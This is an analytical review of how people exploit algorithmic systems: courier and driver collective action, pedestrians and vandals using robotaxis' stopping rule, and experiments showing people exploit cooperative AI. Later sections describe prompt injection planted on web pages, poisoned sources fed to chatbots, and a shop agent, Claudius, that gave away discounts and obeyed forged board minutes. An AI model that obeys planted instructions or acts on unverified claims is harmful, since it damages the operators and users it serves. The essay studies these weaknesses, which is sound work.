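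Cooperation is difficult because people can benefit without taking part. Hardt and colleagues show that if joining costs *c* and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when the group's success, *S*(α), is greater than *c* / (1 − γ). The larger the outsiders' share, the more successful the group has to be before anyone has a reason to join. In #DeclineNow that share can be large, because the next courier gets the higher pay even if he never declines an order.

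A similar approach might work on a dispatch system that learns what pay couriers will accept. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) reviews research on using predictions of whether a worker will take a job to set pay. If enough couriers refused low-paying orders from one district, such a system might learn to make higher initial offers there. But if it learned each courier's preferences separately, it could keep sending the low-paying orders to those who accept them.

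### Rival groups and other limits

Groups trying to influence the same algorithm can undermine each other, which favours the platform. In tests described in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when another group acted at the same time. Such conflicts could easily arise on a large platform, where couriers in different cities may want different things. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) develops a theory in which the result depends on the groups' sizes and how closely their aims agree.

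*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines models trained with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. The noise also makes collective action harder, because it weakens the influence of a group that coordinates its data. A platform that uses differential privacy to protect its workers' privacy could therefore also become harder to manipulate.

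Customers and fans also organise this way. *Sync or Sink* (2025), which analyses how noise and competing groups limit success, cites a study of fans who develop a shared understanding of algorithms and then act together. It also cites a report on Taylor Swift fans who shared tips for making an old album less visible when she released a new recording of it. *Common Ground*, a 2026 FAccT research workshop, puts #DeclineNow in the same broad category as coordinated changes to data, and treats leaving a platform together as a separate strategy.

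### Cheating or self-defence

The drivers at the airport justified the surges by saying that Uber took 35% to 40% of the fare and that they could no longer cover their expenses. Lyft replied that most drivers averaged $20 an hour. In a statement about a later strike at the same airport, reported by WUSA9, Uber said that drivers in the region averaged over $32 an hour while active on the app. Neither statement mentions the cost of running a car. Zalmanson argues that drivers who can't understand a system, and suspect that it lowers their pay, try to regain some control by gaming it.

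The platforms' secrecy justifies some of these exploits better than others. Couriers who used an old app to see the full tip needed that information to decide whether a job was worth taking. A courier writing in Fortune (2023) argues that platforms hide tips to get drivers to gamble on poorly paid orders. At the airport, though, drivers already knew the fare was too low for them, and they made passengers pay for a shortage that did not exist. Hanging phones in trees is the hardest to defend, because the drivers lied about their location and took work from people who had the same complaints about Amazon.

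#DeclineNow resembles the earlier borderline example of a courier who turns down jobs she would gladly do in order to push up the pay. The case for calling it bargaining is that employees who strike for higher wages also refuse work they would otherwise do.

*Designing Individualized Policy and Technology Interventions to Improve Gig Work Conditions* (2023) explains that US employees have a protected right to organise, whereas courts can treat joint action by independent contractors as an illegal cartel. A courier working as a contractor can therefore refuse a $4 order on her own, but may run a legal risk if she agrees with others to refuse it. This weakens the argument that contractors should negotiate openly instead of gaming the app.

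### What European platforms will have to disclose

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses the secrecy of dispatch algorithms. Member states have to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms will have to tell workers when automated systems are used to monitor them or to make decisions such as allocating jobs and setting pay. They must explain what kinds of data these systems use, which main factors affect the decisions and how important each factor is, including how a worker's own behaviour counts. They do not have to publish the exact formula. They must also give reasons for suspending an account or refusing payment.

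Disclosure at this level would have added little to what the people in the three cases already knew. The drivers in Chicago had worked out that distance mattered, and Uber drivers know that fares rise when cars are scarce. An exact threshold, such as the number of drivers online at which a surge begins, would be much more useful for gaming the system, but a platform can explain its main factors without revealing the threshold.

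Honest drivers could gain more from disclosure. A courier who learns that restarting the app has no effect can stop wasting time on it, and one who learns that declining doesn't reduce future offers can refuse bad jobs without worrying. Disclosure might also make it harder for a middleman to sell inside knowledge. If DoorDash confirmed that every refusal raises the next offer, more couriers would probably decline, but that would give DoorDash a reason to set the first offer higher.

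Another part of the Directive may do more to help drivers game the system. It requires platforms to give workers a way to contact each other privately, without being monitored by the platform. The drivers at Reagan National could coordinate because they shared a car park, but couriers spread across a city usually have no such meeting place. A private channel would let them compare offers and discuss their conditions, and also agree on when to switch off their apps.

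## Self-driving cars and other machines that always give way

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, now carry passengers in several American cities, and they stop when a person is in the way. The operator wants the car to stop, so this is not a blind spot like KataGo's misreading of a ring. But people who know the car will stop can take advantage of it to cross the road sooner, stage a protest or trap the passengers.

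### Chicken at a crossing

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car approaching the same spot are in a similar situation. Suppose whoever waits loses five seconds, and a collision is as bad for each side as losing 1,000 seconds. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the pedestrian's result and the second is the car's.

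| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −1,000, −1,000 | 0, −5 |
| Pedestrian waits | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. In one equilibrium of this game, the pedestrian goes and the car stops. In another, the car goes and the pedestrian waits. In a third, both choose at random. A side that waits loses five seconds, while a side that goes loses, on average, 1,000 seconds times the chance that the other side goes too. The two losses are equal when that chance is 5 / 1,000, so each side goes 0.5% of the time, and they collide in one encounter in 40,000.

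The numbers are the same for both sides, so neither has an advantage. But if the pedestrian knows the car always stops, she can ignore the "Car goes" column. She then loses nothing by going and five seconds by waiting, so she goes every time.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises a model published in a planning journal's 2018 volume. Millard-Ball observes that on most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them more and the driver might be drunk or distracted. Self-driving cars don't get drunk or distracted, and they obey the law. If the car has room to brake, pedestrians can therefore cross whenever they like, and cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane. He expects this to make self-driving cars slow in dense city centres. Cities might respond with fences and stricter enforcement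 against jaywalking, or give the streets over to pedestrians.

This was a prediction from theory. *Driving Change*, an article from his university, UC Santa Cruz, mentions that he had not yet tried stepping in front of a self-driving car. The prediction also requires pedestrians to know which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Suppose that all cars look alike and 2% of human drivers would fail to stop. With the numbers in the table, stepping out is worth the risk only if the chance of meeting a car that doesn't stop is below 0.5%, which means that more than three-quarters of the cars must be self-driving. If pedestrians can recognise a robotaxi by the sensors on its roof, they can step out in front of it however few self-driving cars are on the road.

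How much time the cars would lose depends on how many people want to cross. If λ people per second arrive at random, all of them step out, and the car needs a clear gap of τ seconds, its average wait is:

(*e*^(λτ) − 1) / λ − τ

A car that needs a five-second gap between pedestrians waits about 1.5 seconds on average when six people cross each minute. The average wait rises to 17 seconds with 30 people a minute, and to well over two minutes with 60. The delay would hardly matter in a quiet suburb, but a car outside a busy station might barely move.

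### A car that might not stop

A small chance that the car won't stop can be enough to make people wait. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a cyclist and a car at a junction. For the self-driving car, stopping is the best choice whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist always goes. With a human driver, there is an equilibrium in which the driver goes only 2.7% of the time, but the cyclist yields 94% of the time. In a simulation of a million encounters, collisions became less frequent as the share of self-driving cars rose, because those cars always stop.

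Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, review their work on a more detailed model called Sequential Chicken. The car and the pedestrian approach the crossing point over a series of turns, and on each turn both choose at the same moment whether to move one square or two. If the car is *y* squares away and the pedestrian *x*, the value of their position is:

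*V*(*y*, *x*) = the value of a two-by-two game with the outcomes *V*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1), *V*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2), *V*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) and *V*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2)

A computer can solve this contest between a car and a pedestrian by starting with the positions next to the crossing point and working backwards. When the two are equally far away, each should yield with a low probability at first and a higher one as they get closer. Once one slows down and the other doesn't, the other crosses first. Very occasionally, neither yields in time and they collide. The small risk of a collision persuades some pedestrians to let the car through.

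The earlier table shows how small the threat could be. A pedestrian should wait if the chance that the car won't stop is above 5 / *C*, where *C* is the number of seconds she would give up to avoid a collision. If *C* is five million seconds (about 58 days), she should wait even if the chance is just over one in a million.

### The objection to a deliberate threat

For the threat to be real, someone has to program the car to hit people on purpose. Camara and Fox call this undesirable and unethical. They add that courts might treat a death as premeditated if it resulted from a programmer's decision rather than an error, and that engineers have almost no precedent for systems that deliberately harm the public.

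The low probability doesn't remove the objection. If people still stepped out in front of such cars ten million times a year, a one-in-a-million policy would cause about ten deliberate collisions. Some victims would be people the threat couldn't deter, such as a child running after a ball or a visitor who had never heard of the policy. A careless human driver may be just as dangerous, but nobody made the driver careless to keep pedestrians on the pavement.

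Bluffing is safer but may not work for long. A car could creep forward as if it were about to go while always being ready to brake. Pedestrians would wait if they believed the bluff, but once enough of them had stepped out and seen the car brake, they would stop waiting for it.

Camara and Fox therefore look for milder penalties that a car could impose more often. They mention sounding a horn, spraying water and showing offenders on a video screen, but concentrate on driving uncomfortably close. People generally keep strangers at least 1.2 metres away, so a car that came slightly closer than a pedestrian liked would make her uncomfortable without touching her. It is unclear whether even this would be legal, and a person who wants to block the car may not mind the discomfort.

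### Twenty-seven pedestrians and a very slow car

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving car. A person on board could cut the power. For safety, the car went no faster than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps so that they moved slowly too. The volunteers knew that the car would sometimes try to pass first.

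When the pedestrian and the car were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. Pedestrians became more likely to yield as the gap closed, much as the model predicts. But the model fitted best on the assumption that they considered a collision only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers may have trusted the person on board the car to prevent a collision, and that the three-second figure may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss.

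That person made three emergency stops. All the volunteers involved later said they had been deliberately testing him and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. This matches Millard-Ball's prediction on a small scale, since people who were sure something would stop the car pushed harder. But no group faced a car that always yielded, so the experiment doesn't show how much the threat helped. Camara and Fox describe earlier virtual reality tests in which the car could hit participants, who cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

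### What people have done to robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless car stopped it from moving until someone removed the cone. They filmed themselves doing this to Waymo and Cruise cars to protest against plans to let both companies expand in the city.

Other people have used the stopping rule against passengers. Griffith's March 2026 *New York Times* report, *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, describes several cases. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and harassed a passenger, Amina Green, while the car waited for them to move. That year, a man also tried to cover the sensors of a self-driving car that had stopped with passengers in it.

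In January 2026 a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support staff told the passengers the company would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The software also doesn't let passengers drive. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the attacker, he moved away, and the car drove off. A police report supports Fulop's account.

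Passengers disagree about what this means for their safety. Fulop stopped using Waymo at night. Five people on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, but he felt safer than he would have with a driver, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). The car's cameras were recording, and he thought a frightened driver might have pressed him to hand over his phone or wallet. Green still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing services, where drivers had made her uncomfortable.

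These attacks have continued. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that another passenger was left helpless and in danger while someone vandalised a Waymo. A Waymo spokesperson told Griffith that what happened to Fulop was a "rare occurrence". Individual stories can't confirm or refute that without a count of such attacks and of the trips without incident.

There is less evidence about ordinary pedestrians who step out in front of self-driving cars to save time. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and an analysis of video recordings, which they interpret as showing that pedestrians may take advantage of self-driving vehicles once they understand them. Press reports would miss this behaviour even if it were common, because a pedestrian saving a few seconds isn't news.

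### Waymo's more assertive cars

In late 2025 Waymo confirmed that it had changed how its cars drive. Electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that they hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and overtake faster. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Human Progress' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, an extract from a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports his view that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

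Some passengers benefited. One resident had avoided taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, and possibly better. But observers also saw illegal U-turns, fast acceleration at pedestrian crossings and cars that slowed down at stop signs without stopping. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the *Journal*'s reporter, also mentions abrupt lane changes. A 65-year-old business owner in the original article, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), had mixed feelings. She didn't want to be behind a Waymo that came to a complete stop in a quiet neighbourhood with nobody around.

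*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and getting in the way of emergency crews. Waymo's own data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Both findings can be true, because a count of injuries doesn't include close calls. Without a comparison from before Waymo changed its cars' driving style, the close calls can't be attributed to that change.

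Waymo's change made its cars bolder towards traffic and obstacles, but it doesn't amount to the threat in Sequential Chicken. SFist noted in March 2026 that the cars were still very cautious near crosswalks when pedestrians were around. When a man attacked Fulop's car after the change, the car still waited until the man had moved away. Other drivers may find a bolder car harder to cut off, but a person can still stop it by standing in front of it.

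### Crossing, protesting and smashing windows

Not all of this behaviour exploits the car. When a pedestrian uses a crosswalk where she has the right of way, the car yields to her as the operator intends. If she used to wait there for fear of bad drivers, robotaxis now let her use a right she already had. Someone who steps out mid-block because he knows the car will brake is exploiting it, although he delays the passengers by only a few seconds.

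The activists with cones also exploited the cars, but to make a public point, as the #DeclineNow couriers did when they refused low-paid orders. A small chance that the car wouldn't stop would not have discouraged them, because the cone immobilised the car without anyone standing in front of it. The men who trapped Green used the stopped car to get at the person inside. They might well have backed away from a car that could hit them, but so would an innocent bystander in front of it.

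Vandalism often has little to do with how the car drives. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025 against immigration raids, people sprayed Waymos with graffiti and set them on fire, which they could have done to any parked car. The stopping rule does make a robotaxi an easier target, because it won't drive away from a crowd. But a car that pushed through the crowd would be much more dangerous than an empty car on fire.

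Robotaxis also block roads when nobody is exploiting them. Griffith mentions cars that drove in circles or got lost in a parking garage. Barmann reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state about Waymos that worsened a traffic jam on 4 July 2026. A count of stopped robotaxis would overstate how often people exploit them.

### Playing the same game with a person and with an AI

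Pedestrians might take advantage of a cautious car because it is predictable, or because they feel less obliged to be considerate to a machine. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested the second possibility in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people recruited on Amazon's online labour market. Each participant played one game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI, for points worth two cents each in most of the games. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

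In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. In Chicken, cooperating corresponds to slowing down. If both players cooperate, each gets 70 points. If only one does, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100, and if neither does, both get nothing. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

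| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% |

Participants trusted the AI about as much as a person but took more from it. In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 79% for a person. In Chicken the figures were 70% and 67%. These results contradicted the researchers' initial suspicion that people would cooperate less with an AI because they expected it to be selfish.

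Players also didn't seem to be trying to beat the machine. In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates can finish ahead by refusing to cooperate, but earns 50 points instead of 100. Players cooperated only slightly less with the AI than with a human in this game, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The Reciprocity game tested how people respond when the other player has already taken a risk for them with nothing extra to gain. They could split the reward equally or keep it all. Those who kept it felt significantly less guilty if the other player was an AI.

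The evidence is weakest for Chicken, the game most like a road crossing. The researchers repeated the Trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI, and told half of the participants that it earned money for an institution. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but in Chicken they cooperated more than before. The researchers attribute this partly to people being less willing to exploit the AI and partly to their being more cautious in general, possibly because of the pandemic.

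### Guilt in Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI, a much smaller gap than among Americans (75% and 34%). In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players cooperated with people and with the AI at almost the same rate (41% and 42%).

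Participants who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 for an AI and about the same for a person. Guilt may explain the difference in behaviour, but the study shows only that the two are correlated. The researchers suggest that people in Japan may be more inclined to believe that robots have feelings, worry more about their reputation, or be more likely to think of a human who benefits from the machine.

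The data can't show that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan, although the paper's summary describes it that way. Across both games, cooperation in Japan was eight percentage points lower with an AI than with a person, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it was real. There is stronger evidence that the Japanese exploit AI less than Americans do, though it comes mainly from the Trust game.

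Karpus and colleagues also cite a British study that found people there were as ready to exploit AI as people in the United States. Another study found that people in China consider it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than one with a human driver.

People also seem to be less honest with machines. *The art of compensation* cites an experiment in which participants could earn more by cheating. They cheated more against machines than against people, and preferred to play with machines. It also cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which concluded that people become more selfish with computer players and try to exploit them. In another experiment, groups of three people and three AI agents had to avoid a shared loss. The agents had been good at avoiding it, but the mixed groups succeeded no more often than groups of people, although their human members kept more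 money on average. Like the shop agent that handed out discounts, the AI agents helped others at their own expense.

### From a few cents to a real street

The stakes were much lower in the games than at a street crossing. In the American version of Chicken, the AI cooperated about 69% of the time, so participants earned 55 points on average by cooperating and 69 by refusing, a difference worth 29 cents. A participant who guessed wrong lost at most the bonus, while a pedestrian who wrongly guesses that a car will stop may die. People may therefore exploit self-driving cars less than they exploited the AI in the games, at least until they have seen many robotaxis stop.

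On the other hand, a robotaxi is more predictable than the AI in the games, which refused to cooperate almost a third of the time. It also meets the same people repeatedly, so they can learn its habits, whereas participants played only once. Drivers who cut in on a robotaxi also face less danger than someone on foot. Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers, warns in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that self-driving cars will create traffic jams on side roads if nobody lets them in.

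Another difference is that the AI's points mostly benefited no one, whereas delaying a robotaxi delays the person inside. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its earnings went to a human. A visible passenger might therefore make pedestrians more considerate towards a robotaxi than towards a delivery robot. But being a passenger didn't protect Fulop, whose attacker was angry with him for being a customer.

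In the experiments, people had similar expectations of human and machine partners, so the results isolate the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine. A robotaxi is both a machine and more certain to stop than a human driver, and Millard-Ball's argument depends only on that greater certainty. Researchers could separate the two effects by recording how often people step out in front of the same model of self-driving car with and without a person in the driver's seat. If people who knew the car was driving itself stepped out just as often when someone was in the seat, that would suggest that its predictability matters more than any lack of guilt.

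## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases range from a board game to a street crossing, but they exploit only six kinds of weakness:

- a blind spot, such as KataGo's misreading of rings;
- an unverified claim, where the system acts on what somebody tells or shows it without checking;
- a satisfied proxy, where somebody raises a measurement without supplying what it stands for;
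- data taken for instructions, as in prompt injection;
- an untrusted source, where a chatbot repeats what a planted page says;
- a predictable policy, where the system behaves as its operator designed it to and somebody plans around that.

Some cases involve more than one of these weaknesses. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, assigns each attack one primary class based on its decisive mechanism, while accepting that mechanisms can overlap in larger incidents. The table below does the same. One way to find the decisive weakness is to ask what the operator would have had to change to stop the exploit. The Chicago drivers who hung phones in trees relied on a predictable policy, because they knew that Amazon's app favoured the nearest phone. But their scheme would have failed if Amazon had checked where the drivers themselves were, so the table lists it as an unverified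 claim. At Reagan National Airport, checking would not have helped, because the drivers' apps really were off.

The skill column refers to using an exploit once somebody has found it.

| Case | Weakness | Motive | Skill needed | Who bore the loss | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring attack on KataGo | Blind spot | Testing, play | Strong amateur | Nobody | No, variations still won |
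| OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot | Blind spot | Play | Varied by method | Nobody | Unknown |
| Discounts from Claudius | Proxy (customer approval) | Gain, play | None | The shop | Partly |
| Forged board minutes | Unverified claim | Testing | Persuasion | The shop | Unknown |
| One-dollar Tahoe | Data taken for instructions | Play | Very little | Nobody | Dealer removed the chatbot |
| 80% discount | Proxy (customer approval) | Gain | Persuasion | No confirmed loss | Checkout rejected the code |
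| Free use of Rufus | Data taken for instructions | Gain | Little | Amazon | No, users got past the filter |
| Padded essays, keyword lists | Proxy | Gain, testing | Little | Honest students | Only against BABEL's essays |
| Hidden praise in papers | Data taken for instructions | Gain, self-protection | Little | Other authors | Partly |
| Hot-dog article | Untrusted source | Testing | Little | Nobody | No, a similar claim worked |
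| Copies of Russell & Bromley's shop | Untrusted source | Gain | Building a website | Shoppers | Unknown |
| Pravda network | Untrusted source | Political influence | Money more than skill | Readers | No, new domains appeared |
| Airport surges | Predictable policy | Gain, self-protection | Coordination | Passengers | Probably not |
| Phones in trees | Unverified claim | Gain | Some technical skill | Other drivers | Apparently |
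| #DeclineNow | Predictable policy | Self-protection, protest | Coordination | DoorDash, waiting customers | DoorDash kept the rule |
| Blocking robotaxis | Predictable policy | Protest, gain, harassment | None | Passengers, operators | Operators kept the rule |

People who exploited a system for gain often harmed someone other than its operator, such as honest students, shoppers or rival drivers. The operator then has less reason to fix the weakness quickly. Amazon, for example, seems to have changed its app only after drivers who were losing work complained and the press reported the scheme.

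Hikaru Nakamura's win over the chess program Rybka involved two types of weakness. Rybka overvalued its extra material in a blocked position, which is a blind spot. It would also break a deadlock to avoid a draw whenever it evaluated its position as better, which is a predictable policy. Changing either might have prevented the loss. Katherine Long's forged board minutes combined a false claim about who ran the shop with an order to stop charging. The table lists them as an unverified claim because a human manager who believed the minutes would have followed the order too.

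### Dattijo and Jo's explanation

Dattijo and Jo's 2025 review gives a single explanation for people's successes against AI in games, cybersecurity and finance. According to *Human Strategic Innovation Against AI Systems*, a summary of the review by the consultancy OwnYourAI, they concluded that people succeed by developing new strategies outside the systems' training distributions. The summary links this to human strengths such as abstract reasoning and the ability to reframe a problem.

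Two of the examples in the summary fit this explanation only partly. The ring attack lies outside the games KataGo learned from, but a program discovered it, not a person. Rybka relied on hand-written rules, so it had no training distribution in the sense that KataGo does. OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot is a better example. Players worked out on their own that they could lead its foot soldiers around the map, and a bot that practises against itself would probably have seen little of that.

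Examples of rings taught KataGo to beat the attacks it had already met. More examples wouldn't protect robotaxis or surge pricing software in the same way, because people exploit these systems in situations they can already handle. If a robotaxi's developers added more examples of pedestrians stepping out, the car would stop more reliably and stepping out would become safer. Surge pricing software raises the fare when drivers go offline, just as its designers intended.

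The thesis also explains little about shops and chatbots. Asking a shop for a discount is a very ordinary request, and Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in because it was trained to be a helpful assistant. Long's Soviet vending machine was unusual, but Rob Barry got free goods by making up a company rule, which is a common kind of lie. People who plant web pages often exploit a gap in what others have published, not in the chatbot's training.

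Unusual strategies often fail. In the coffee bean experiment, GPT-5 took a loss on very few of the strange offers. A review of people's victories leaves out most of the odd ideas that didn't work. People can also easily decide after a win that the winning move must have been outside the training distribution. To properly test whether people win more often outside it, researchers would have to specify in advance which situations the training covered, then compare how often people win inside and outside them.

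### How people find exploits

Of the weaknesses in the table, only the ring came from a long computer search. This fits a remark by Apruzzese and colleagues that "real attackers don't compute gradients". Gradients show how small changes to an input would shift a model's output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) explains that they could not identify anyone who had used such calculations in a real attack. Language models have since made it easy to build programs that search for profitable lies, so this may not stay true.

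Most people found exploits by trying things, which works best when the result comes quickly. Suppose one idea in 100 fools a marking program. A pupil who gets each mark within a second would find one that works in less than two minutes of marking time, on average, but the search would take almost two years if a teacher took a week to return each mark. Couriers see only their own offers, so they had to compare them with those of other couriers.

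Other weaknesses can be worked out without using the system. Les Perelman used published research to find weaknesses in e-rater, and Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to find them in self-driving cars. An operator can watch for a user who tries 100 variations of a request, but it gets no such warning from someone who reads about the rules and needs only one attempt.

### How exploits spread

Some exploits spread as skills and others as text to copy. To use the ring attack, Pelrine had to study the adversary's games and adjust to different programs. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment and a simulation of how people pass on strategies that a machine discovered. Such a strategy can have a lasting effect on what people do if it is non-trivial, learnable and clearly advantageous. The ring attack meets all three conditions.

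An exploit made of text can spread even if it rarely works. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for instructions planted for language models. They confirmed 15,387, of which 95% came from 54 templates. One template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 web servers involved. They then had 13 models summarise pages that contained 100 of the planted texts. The models followed the planted instruction in only 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). They followed it more often when the software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers.

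People evidently copy these texts without knowing whether they work. A site owner sees no result when a model ignores the instruction, so nothing discourages the next person from copying it. But Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases and close variations, so they would have missed original wordings, which an attacker who cared about results would be more likely to write.

The planted texts also show that people can use the same technique for different reasons. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify automated visitors, while only about 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. In the main part of the search, site operators had put up 81% of the texts. For many of them this was self-defence against software that collects their pages, and the drivers saw their own tactics in much the same way.

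### What ends an exploit

Operators ended some exploits without repairing the weakness, as the Chevrolet dealer did by removing its chatbot. Others ended because people lost interest, as Anthropic's employees did. Some exploits continue because the operator wants to keep the behaviour that makes them possible, such as a robotaxi's readiness to stop.

The time from discovery to repair is hard to measure, partly because it depends on what counts as a repair. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training within weeks, but a new variation of the attack won 56% of games against the version released about a year and a half later. Perelman and his students built the BABEL Generator in 2014, and ETS researchers described a detector for its essays in 2018.

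Better figures exist for ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models find software flaws, gives 44 days as the median time Chrome's developers took in 2025 to fix flaws reported by outsiders. The Zero Day Initiative, which handles such reports, gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. Whether a flaw gets fixed also depends on how it is reported. Maintainers fixed the flaws in 82 of 87 carefully selected reports from one AI program, Big Sleep, but in only 5% to 26% of reports sent in bulk.

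Someone who discovers a weakness in an AI system may have nobody to tell. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting weaknesses and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their reporting policies. Prompt injection was eligible for a report in 71% of cases, jailbreaks in 27% and false statements by a model in 17%. They left out businesses that only install a chatbot on their website, such as the car dealer and the British shop. Small businesses of that kind probably have even less of a reporting procedure.

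Reporting a weakness doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers told 67 suppliers of AI email assistants and related software about prompt injection flaws. Twenty-two acknowledged the risk, but the flaws were still open when the paper came out. The paper's summary of results doesn't give the time between the first report and publication, so these figures can't be compared with Chrome's 44 days.

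Khodayari and colleagues measured how long planted text lasts. They looked up archived copies of the pages where they had found such text in October 2025, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained it. This shows how long site owners leave an instruction in place, not how long it works on models. A model might have learned to ignore the instruction months before the owner removes it, or might still follow the same instruction afterward if it appears elsewhere.

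### Exploits that never make the news

The table contains many jokes and tests because those are the exploits people publish. Chris Bakke posted about the one-dollar Tahoe because it was funny, and Thomas Germain ranked himself as a hot-dog champion so he could write about it. Someone who finds a chatbot that gives 15% off has good reason to keep it secret. The shop may not notice the discounts, or may not want to admit to them.

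Researchers' lists of attacks have a similar bias. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines published examples of supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a collection kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. It argues that many do not count as real-world attacks, in some cases because academics carried them out without malice. These demonstrations show that a weakness exists, but not that criminals find it worth using.

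Failed attempts are also missing. If 200 customers ask a chatbot for a free car and one gets a written promise, the public sees only the screenshot of that promise. The Reddit story about the British shop became known because the customer asked for so much that the owner sought legal advice. A request for 20% off might have succeeded without anyone writing about it.

The cost to companies is equally hard to see. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had kept quiet about the cost. They also could not include private companies such as OpenAI, even though only one of the companies they studied was linked to more incidents than OpenAI.

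### What incident databases can count

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter such a database. The harm must be detectable, and somebody must recognise it as a failure of AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition of an incident.

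Small differences at each filter compound because the chances multiply. Suppose a funny and obvious exploit has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters. Its chance of reaching the database is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A quiet one might have a 10% chance of detection and a 50% chance at each of the other five filters, which gives 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.3%. The funny exploit would then be about 170 times as likely to be recorded as the quiet one. These percentages are invented, but Mengesha and colleagues do expect acute, dramatic and plainly AI-related events reported in English to have a high chance of inclusion.

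The two best-known databases differ greatly in size. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database (AIID) listed 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor listed 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards that had not yet caused harm. The OECD uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It may count one event as separate incidents if articles about it appear more than four days apart, which inflates the total. The AIID relies on volunteers, and 123 named contributors made 84% of its submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) therefore warns that such data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

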